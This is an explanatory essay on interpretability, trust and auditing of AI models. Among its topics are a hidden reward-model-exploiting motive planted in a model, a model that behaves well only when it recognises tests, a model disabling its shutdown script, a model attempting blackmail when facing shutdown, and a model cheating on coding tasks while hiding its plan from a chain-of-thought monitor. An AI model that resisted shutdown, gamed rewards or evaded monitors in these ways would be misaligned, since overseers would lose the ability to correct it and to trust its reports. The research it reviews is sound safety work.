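The theorem doesn't cover every use of interpretability, because it requires the explanation to depend only on things the decision-maker already has. A nurse who reads only the model's reply could learn about a receptionist's note from an explanation that mentions it. An auditor doesn't know what kind of model she has, so an explanation can also give her information that is in neither the input nor the output.

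Suppose half of the models an auditor examines recognise dangerous combinations of symptoms, and the other half answer "Yes" whenever a message contains the word "chest". Both kinds answer "Yes" to the message about the heavy arm. From that message and answer alone, even an ideal auditor would identify the kind of model correctly only half the time. With a reading that distinguished the two kinds by their activations, she could be right every time. Hullman writes that an explanation can at best help people extract what is already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. That claim is too strong for audits of this kind. An ideal auditor who also had the model's weights could work out the activations herself and would gain nothing from the reading, but no real auditor can do that in her head.

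In this case she could also expose the fault by sending the model a message about a chest cold. Reading the model's internals has a clearer advantage when she doesn't know which message to send.

### Four attempts to correct missed emergencies

Basu and colleagues tested whether information from inside a model could correct its triage mistakes. They used 400 cases. A doctor wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three doctors labelled every case, and 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide.

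Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a free-text reply to each case. A simple program then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent, and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

At layer 23, the best linear probe trained on Qwen's activations had an AUROC of 98.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half.

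Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on this information. One method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Researchers can set the strength of each concept directly. Without any changes to its concepts, Steerling recognised 51 of the 144 hazards. The researchers changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard.

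The other three methods changed Qwen's activations. For one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and increased 20 features associated with hazards. For the remaining two, they subtracted the average activations for hazards Qwen had missed from the average for those it had caught, then added the resulting direction while Qwen wrote its reply. They did this at layer 22 for one method and layer 23 for the other.

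| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
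| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases the doctor wrote. Setting the hazard concepts to zero corrected some mistakes, even though it should have made Steerling less likely to detect a hazard. Doing the same to random concepts worked about as well, so the changes seem to have disturbed the model in general without making use of what the concepts represent.

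Adding the direction to Qwen's activations worked better, but only in large amounts. At strength 1, a random direction corrected 7 missed hazards but lost 7 that Qwen had detected. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, a net loss of 6, while the chosen direction at layer 23 had a net gain of 10. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. The best result would raise Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 (56 percent) of the 144 hazards.

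Even this may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. The counts also leave out the harmless cases. If the direction makes Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone, the nurse could have more false alarms to check.

### How large is the gap between probe and answer?

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen represents and what it does. They subtracted the 45 percent of hazards Qwen detected from the probe's AUROC of 98 percent, but these numbers measure different things. A model that called every case urgent would detect 100 percent of hazards with an AUROC of 50 percent, so this method would give it a gap of minus 50 points.

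A fairer comparison uses accuracy across all cases. The probe at layer 23 classified 96 percent of cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were correct in 70 percent (65 hazards and 216 harmless cases). This gap is 26 points, half the size of the published one.

Some of that gap comes from the program that scored Qwen's replies. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so Qwen often gave advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. The program searched for phrases such as "contact your provider", so it counted these replies as misses. With an improved program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent.

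Basu and colleagues argue that the original program didn't bias their estimates of the four methods, because they used it before and after each change. But the improved program recognised 105 hazards instead of 65, so around 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards may not have been misses. A change that made Qwen write "your doctor" instead of "the patient's doctor" could count as a correction even if the medical advice was the same.

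The probe's score is also hard to interpret because hazards made up 66 percent of the cases the doctor wrote but only 6 percent of the patients' messages. A classifier with no medical knowledge could use only the source, rating every case by the doctor as more dangerous than every patient's message. It would rank a random hazard above a random harmless case 67.3 percent of the time and tie 30.5 percent of the time. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be about 83 percent.

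The real probe did considerably better than this, so it probably detected more than the source. But probes trained on the earliest layer already reached an AUROC of 96 percent, so much of what the best probe used must have been available in the wording before Qwen had processed it much. A high score therefore doesn't show that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger. To measure how well the probe detects danger, the researchers could train and test it separately on each source, although the patients' messages include only 12 hazards, too few for a precise result.

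The sparse autoencoder was also a weak test of its method. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active for each token, about 9 percent of the total. Features that are active so often are less likely to correspond to separate concepts.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to these features, which is possible. But doubling the change and using random features also had no effect, and a mistake in how they applied the change would have produced the same results. They could have checked for such a mistake by making the change so large that it was bound to disrupt Qwen's text.

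The study is good evidence that these attempts at steering did not reliably correct Qwen, but weak evidence that Qwen internally detected nearly all the hazards its answers missed. The researchers also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. Only 6 percent of the real messages contained hazards, so a probe that never flagged anything would be 94 percent accurate on them. To judge whether the probe is useful, the nurse would need to know how many emergencies it catches in real messages and how many extra messages it gives her to read.

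### Similar labels, different effects

Steering features can fail when researchers choose the wrong ones. They usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, as Basu and colleagues did when they searched for features associated with hazards. This shows when the feature is active, but not what it causes.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model answering the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features were active on the word "green". Similar texts activated them most strongly, and they made similar words more likely. When the researchers suppressed one of them, the model answered "Red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer.

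The researchers then looked at which later features each one influenced, giving more weight to features that are often active together. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, so the researchers predicted that it would matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

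A wider test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it had only each feature's top texts. Adding the words each feature directly promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355.

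These groups were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. Still, a score of 0.457 is barely better than chance, so for features like these, the usual evidence for a label is a poor predictor of what changing the feature will do. The connections help, but an auditor who relied on them would still often choose the wrong feature.

The same approach helped in Anthropic's blackmail test, where a model faces shutdown. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail when strengthened. That feature was connected to features about acting out of desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing desperation. A company monitoring the model for desperate behaviour would have a reason to watch that feature first.

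### Finding a hidden motive

If reading a model's internal states gives an auditor a useful lead, she may not need to control them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary English, on a model that other researchers had given a hidden motive.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of its special training used invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents listed 52 supposed mistakes made by reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, Haiku learned to exploit 47 of these supposed mistakes and to hide that it was doing so.

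An AI agent built from Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. Depending on the experiment, the agent could talk to the model, read NLA descriptions, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. The agent succeeded if its report showed the model had learned that its habits exploited mistakes in reward models, and a report that identified only the chocolate habit did not count.

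According to Anthropic, the agent without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts when it had an NLA, and in less than 3 percent when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's description of the reply mentioned known biases of reward models.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits. The NLA helped mostly with finding that connection, since it didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

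When the agent could search all of the training data, the NLA still improved its success rate, because the agent mostly searched the later stages, where it expected to find the cause. When it could search only the data from the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so it did well without the NLA and gained nothing from it. An auditor who has the training data should therefore start with a simple search of all of it.

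The researchers also made some choices that would be harder for an auditor with an unfamiliar model. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on this model had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation. Its own training texts didn't include the invented study, but the model it was copied from had already learned from it. A company could realistically get the same advantage by using a copy of its own model.

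Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports, using instructions that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched the ones they had given 22 reports by hand. They had also added a rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version of the instructions gave too little. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the grading more favourable to methods like theirs. Agreement on reports that weren't used to adjust the instructions would have been better evidence that the grading was fair.

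The test measures how often the agent finds a motive when one exists, but not how often it would wrongly flag a sound model. An auditor needs both rates to calculate the method's value. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are faulty and that she cares only about accuracy. An agent that found 15 percent of the faulty models would identify three, so it would improve her accuracy only if it wrongly flagged fewer than three of the 80 sound ones.

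She could also run the agent repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 15 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of finding the motive at least once. However, attempts on the same model may fail for the same reason, and each additional attempt could produce a false accusation. The agent would be most useful if she could easily check its claims, for example by searching the training data for a study it named.

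### Should practical tasks decide?

The triage study and the hidden-motive test both test whether interpretability helps with a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, argues that much more of the field should work this way. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed by its own and others' progress.

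Part of the team's case comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't tell how useful a smaller error would be. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers the features useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

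The team's example of successful practical work is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in existing tests, but researchers at Anthropic suspected that it was recognising them. When they subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers learned that the perfect score was misleading without having to explain the model fully.

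Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. The team read its chain of thought, which suggested it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

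Critics worry that practical tasks will displace research aimed at understanding networks. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than changing a prompt. If both are judged on the same task, researchers may abandon the methods that explain the most for those that improve the score. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric. Yogesh also objects that an NLA can invent the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor.

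The choice is less stark than this, because a task can test understanding. Google DeepMind's examples include searching for a hidden motive and predicting the effect of changing an activation. The experiment with the two "green" features was a small test of the second kind. The researchers used their understanding of one feature to predict which question it would affect, and they were right. The objection to NLAs is more serious, but even though they sometimes invent things, they can still be useful for suggesting ideas to check.

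A practical task can also be a bad measure of what people care about. Google DeepMind describes a hypothetical lie detector that works only when a model openly states that it should lie. This detector could do very well in a test but miss every lie told without such a statement. The triage study had a realistic task and a clear purpose, but counting "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as a miss still distorted its results.

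Some researchers accept practical tests but don't want them to guide their work from the beginning. Jack Lindsey, who led the audit of Sonnet 4.5, told the Google DeepMind team that he finds such tests useful mainly as a final check. His team started the audit out of curiosity about what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this approach has worked unusually well for Lindsey's team, but attributes part of that success to good judgement and early access to new models. It advises most researchers to explore for a fixed period, whose length depends on the project, and then look for a task that tests what they have found.

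Decision theory can't fully settle this dispute. To calculate the value of a finding, someone has to know which decision it will inform, and exploratory research is often done before anyone knows that. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study that described MLPs as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns retrieve stored information. The study recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways to edit facts in a model. Judging the study by its practical use in 2021 would have missed most of its value. However, this example doesn't show that exploratory research usually turns out to be useful, because people remember the studies that did.

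The clinic's developer has a decision to make, so he can use the practical standard without deciding how the whole field should work. He can try rewording the prompt, retraining the model and steering its activations separately, then compare the results on messages he didn't use to design any of the changes. If rewording the prompt catches as many emergencies as steering does and causes no more false alarms, he has no reason to steer the activations.

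## When does a reading of a model's internals justify trust?

The clinic's developer can compare several fixes and keep the one that works best, but the nurse can't run tests during a shift. If someone tells her that the model's activations show it recognises heart attacks, she has to decide whether to rely on the model for the next patient.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trusting a model as believing it will keep to some contract and accepting the risk that it won't. A contract is anything the person relies on the model to do, written down or not. The nurse might trust the model to catch heart attacks in English messages but not in Portuguese ones. If she reads every message carefully and ignores the model's answer, she takes no risk, so the question of trust doesn't arise.

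Trust is the nurse's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the model, so either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the nurse trusts the model because its screen looks professional. The model may also be trustworthy, since companies with large budgets may produce both good screens and good models. But her trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails, because she would trust it just as much if engineers made it worse and left the screen alone. If she had based her trust on the model's record of catching emergencies, a worse record would have lowered it.

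Distrust can be unwarranted too, as when a nurse ignores a reliable alarm because she dislikes computers. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) concludes that researchers should aim for calibrated trust, which avoids both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, rather than simply more trust.

An explanation can make a model more trustworthy for a particular purpose. Suppose half of the clinic's messages are about chests, and the model is right on 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, so it is right only half the time overall. If a reading of the model reveals this pattern, the nurse can rely on the model's answers about chests and disregard the others. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell when it is correct.

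### More reliance or better reliance?

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it is, and measure their trust again. How much their trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. For example, nurses in a simulation might follow the model's advice 80 percent of the time. If they still follow it 78 percent of the time after researchers substitute a version that misses half the emergencies, most of their trust depended on something other than the model's trustworthiness. The nurses need a fair chance to notice the difference and something to lose if they don't. Jacovi and colleagues warn that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

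Few early experiments were reassuring. Jacovi and colleagues cite one case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool but not significantly more accurate. In another study, even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

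These experiments tested explanations such as highlighted words, so they don't show how people would respond to a description of a model's activations. But a fluent paragraph about what the model was "thinking" could easily be more persuasive than highlighted words, and at least as likely to be wrong.

### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers think people can be justified in relying on a computer without an explanation of how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person if she can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. They call the opacity essential if human limits make such checking impossible. The clinic's model is opaque in this sense, since checking its activations for a single message, at one number per second, would take a person about 46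 days.

Durán and Formanek compare this difficulty with one in mathematics. Nobody can check every whole number, but mathematicians can prove claims about all of them with methods such as induction. For computers, Durán and Formanek rely on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, computational reliabilism, evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

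- verification and validation, which check the program and compare its results with the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that justification must come from showing an algorithm's inner functions and variables.

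Medicine offers examples that support this position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. An account of the clinic model's internals could be just as convincing and just as wrong, so it can't replace checking what happens to patients.

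Reliability also has to mean more than a good average. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but once identifies an innocent person. That error is very serious, though it barely changes the program's accuracy. If the clinic's model is right about 99 percent of 10,000 messages, all 100 of its mistakes could be on messages about heart attacks. A reliabilist can answer that the clinic should test heart attacks separately. That works for every danger the clinic has thought of, and a reading of the model's internals would be most useful for dangers it hasn't thought of.

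### The asthma rule

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes such a danger. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. The team tried both neural networks and programs that produced readable rules, and the neural networks were right more often. But when researchers and doctors read the rules, they found one that recommended sending home pneumonia patients with asthma, even though doctors knew that asthma made complications more likely.

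The rule described a real pattern in the records. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, though nobody could have read it in the networks.

Suppose that 5 percent of these patients develop complications with intensive care and 30 percent without it. A model that predicts 5 percent is accurate on the hospital's records, which show how patients do with intensive care. But the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without it. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had been in intensive care too.

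Both sides can use this case. A reliabilist would say that the team had validated the model for the wrong decision, and that nobody should use it to send patients home until a trial has tested that use. But someone first had to realise that the two decisions were different, and the doctors did so by reading the model's rule. They recognised the mistake only because they already knew about asthma. If the rule had involved an unfamiliar blood marker, they might have accepted it as a discovery.

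### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A three-rule model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

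A judge who reads these rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each item, independently of the others, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

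Rudin's main objection to explaining a black box afterwards is that the explanation usually comes from a second model, which can reproduce the first one's answers without working the same way. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so an explanatory model could use a rule about race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. It would predict most of the program's answers correctly but misrepresent how the program reached them. Rudin adds that an explanation that matched the original in every case would make the original unnecessary.

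This objection also applies to sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which are separate models from the network they explain. It applies less to interventions, because a researcher who deletes "can this wait" and reruns the message is testing the original network. Her finding about that phrase can be exactly right even if she knows little about the rest of the computation. Explanations of black boxes are bound to be incomplete, but Rudin's claim that they must be wrong is too strong.

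Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. But this argument is strongest for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. No short list of rules could cover all the ways patients describe a heavy arm. The clinic could use a language model to extract the symptoms from each message and a readable list of rules to decide what is urgent. The nurse could check the rules and compare the extracted symptoms with the message, but the extraction would still depend on a network she can't read.

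Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either law would require the seller to compare the models, which it is better able to do than the clinic.

Choosing a readable model that is less accurate may lead to deaths, and some critics have called the preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. A highly accurate alarm is useless if nurses ignore it. The clinic should still find out whether nurses work better with the readable system or only feel safer with it.

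### Explanations that leave things out

Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the simplification gives a good understanding of why pressure rises with temperature. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that simplified explanations of AI systems can provide understanding in the same way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more practical case that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

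Whether a simplification is harmless depends on how someone wants to use it. A description of the model that covers only the most common symptoms may be good enough for a new nurse who wants a rough idea of how the model works. But an auditor can't use it to decide whether the model is safe for stoical patients, because it leaves out the cases she is asking about.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject is often a greater obstacle than the model's opacity. Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can help them understand the disease even if they can't follow its computation. By contrast, anyone could read the asthma rule in the pneumonia example, but it was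 misleading without evidence of how patients fare outside intensive care. Likewise, a perfect reading of the clinic's model would establish what it treats as urgent, but doctors would still need medical evidence to establish whether it is right.

Explanation also takes time. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model it as a search for something the explainer and the listener both already understand. In the simplest version, every concept the explainer has connects to every other, and the explainer tries them one at a time. The expected number of attempts is:

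E(T) = N / (K + 1)

The explainer has N concepts, and the listener shares K of them. If an engineer has 100 relevant concepts and the nurse shares 4 of them, the engineer will need 20 attempts on average, or five if she shares 19. Each failed attempt also makes it seem more likely that they share few concepts, so it can be rational to give up even though a good explanation exists.

The nurse may then have to trust the engineer. Truong and colleagues consider this an inferior substitute, because she can't adapt knowledge she has only taken on trust or pass it on properly. They also warn that a language model can offer an easy but spurious explanation, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones. The formula describes an honest explainer who keeps searching until they find a true connection, but a model that makes up a connection can satisfy the listener on the first attempt.

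### Five tests for a reading

If the clinic wants to rely on a reading of its model, it needs to know how good the reading is. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating such claims on five dimensions, and they don't think any one is enough alone.

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example for the urgency direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Removing the direction changes the answer as much as its score predicts |
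| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the finding explains | The direction matters for most triage answers, not only those about chests |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Reworded messages and new random seeds give the same result |
| Causal validity | Whether the part is necessary, sufficient and specific | Removing the direction ruins triage but not translation |
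| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Nurses who read it predict the model's new answers better |

Barez and colleagues give a formula for each check. Explanation utility, for instance, is the probability that people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation minus the probability without it. If nurses predict 60 percent of new answers without an explanation and 75 percent with one, its utility is 0.15. The formula for necessity compares the model's performance before and after researchers remove a component:

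necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / original performance)

The necessity score can understate a direction's importance because it doesn't account for correct guesses. Suppose the clinic's model correctly classifies 90 percent of an equal mix of urgent and routine messages, and removing the urgency direction reduces it to guessing, which is right 50 percent of the time. The necessity score is only 0.44, although the model has lost all its ability to tell the messages apart. Subtracting 50 percentage points from both accuracies before calculating the score raises it to 1. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas aren't the only reasonable ones and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

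They also recommend stating in advance which model, layers and behaviour a claim covers, comparing the method with simple alternatives such as random directions, and reporting the results on all five dimensions, including failures. Researchers often present selected examples, which can make a method look more reliable than it is. An auditor who receives a report with no failures should ask how the researchers chose their examples.

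Even careful work can leave people too confident. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception. Suppose an auditor initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that such a circuit existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation. Even if the team was certain to recognise the circuit in the part it examined, her estimate should fall only to about 15 percent. Barez and colleagues want researchers to say what they searched, as in "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores".

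A thorough explanation of a small network may also need revision. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks had learned certain operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. If this can happen with small networks that learn exact mathematical tasks, the clinic should treat any explanation of its language model as provisional.

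### How a good reading goes out of date

A reading can pass all five tests and later become false, for example because the system meets new conditions. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used software to design a circuit that could distinguish two audio tones. According to Nautilus, the circuit worked almost perfectly, but it depended on tiny electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. It failed when Thompson copied the design to another batch of components or changed the temperature of the room.

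Readings of language models have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that new slang or another language could cause a method that did well on a standard test to fail. Such failures can occur without any error message. If the clinic's probe stops detecting urgency in teenagers' messages, it will mark them as routine.

Further training can have the same effect. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, urgent messages averaged (3, 1), routine ones averaged (1, 1), and the probe flagged any message whose first number was above 2. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes the model to write more politely, and urgent messages now average (1, 3). The model may sort patients as well as before, but the old probe no longer flags the average urgent message, because its first number is now only 1. The clinic therefore has to test the probe again after every update, even one unrelated to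 triage.

Training against the reading is even riskier. Suppose the developer finds a direction that is active when the model plays down symptoms to shorten the queue, and penalises the model whenever a probe detects it. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer playing down symptoms, or by encoding the same tendency along a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Training rewards both changes equally. If the second happens, the model will still play down symptoms but the probe will no longer detect it, so the developer will have lost his means of noticing the behaviour.

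In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote its plan in its chain of thought. Under strong training pressure to avoid thoughts that a monitor flagged, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning the plan. The experiment concerned text, and activations might be harder to disguise through training. But Barez and colleagues list this kind of evasion as an unsolved problem for monitors that read a model's internals.

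The developer can reduce the risk by correcting the behaviour with examples of good triage and keeping the probe out of the training, so that it can still be used to check the result. He might also keep several other readings out of the training, although they add little protection if they all depend on the same direction. Barez and colleagues recommend combining readings with tests of behaviour, tracking both on live data, and having the system switch to a cautious response when either fails. At the clinic, that could mean sending every message to a nurse until someone has found the fault.

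### What outsiders can check

Most clinics won't have the model's weights and will depend on what its developer publishes. AI companies release each new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included evidence from the model's internals. When researchers in the audit suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, it misbehaved more. This evidence counted against a reassuring result, which makes it more credible than a reading that only confirmed the model was safe.

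An outsider can repeat many of the behavioural tests in a system card by sending prompts to the public model. But she can't suppress a direction or train a probe without the weights, and she can't check how many other directions the researchers tried. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "trust by proxy" for cases where non-experts trust a model because experts have examined it. The non-experts' trust in the model is then warranted only if their trust in the experts is, and the experts may work for the company that sells the model.

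Outsiders can test much more when a company releases the weights and the tools. Dingeto and Denamganaï were able to test a natural language autoencoder because it was public, and they showed that one can learn little about individual claims from its reconstruction score. Publication also creates a risk, because someone who knows which features a monitor uses can try to write prompts that don't activate them. Barez and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure, including fixing problems before publishing the details, but they don't think the risk justifies restricting interpretability research. For a closed model, a company could let independent auditors run their own interventions on the weights and publish the results without revealing which features its monitor uses.

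### What European law requires

Rudin pointed out in 2018 that the EU's data protection rules might give people a right to an explanation, but didn't make clear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used for emergency patient triage. Providers must make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may be unsafe.

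The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

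None of these requirements obliges a provider to read a model's activations, and the Act sets no test for whether an explanation matches the computation behind an answer. A provider might meet the transparency duty with good test results and clear instructions. If it also gave the nurse a written account of the model's internal states, the duty on automation bias would be a reason to check whether she then caught more or fewer of the model's mistakes.
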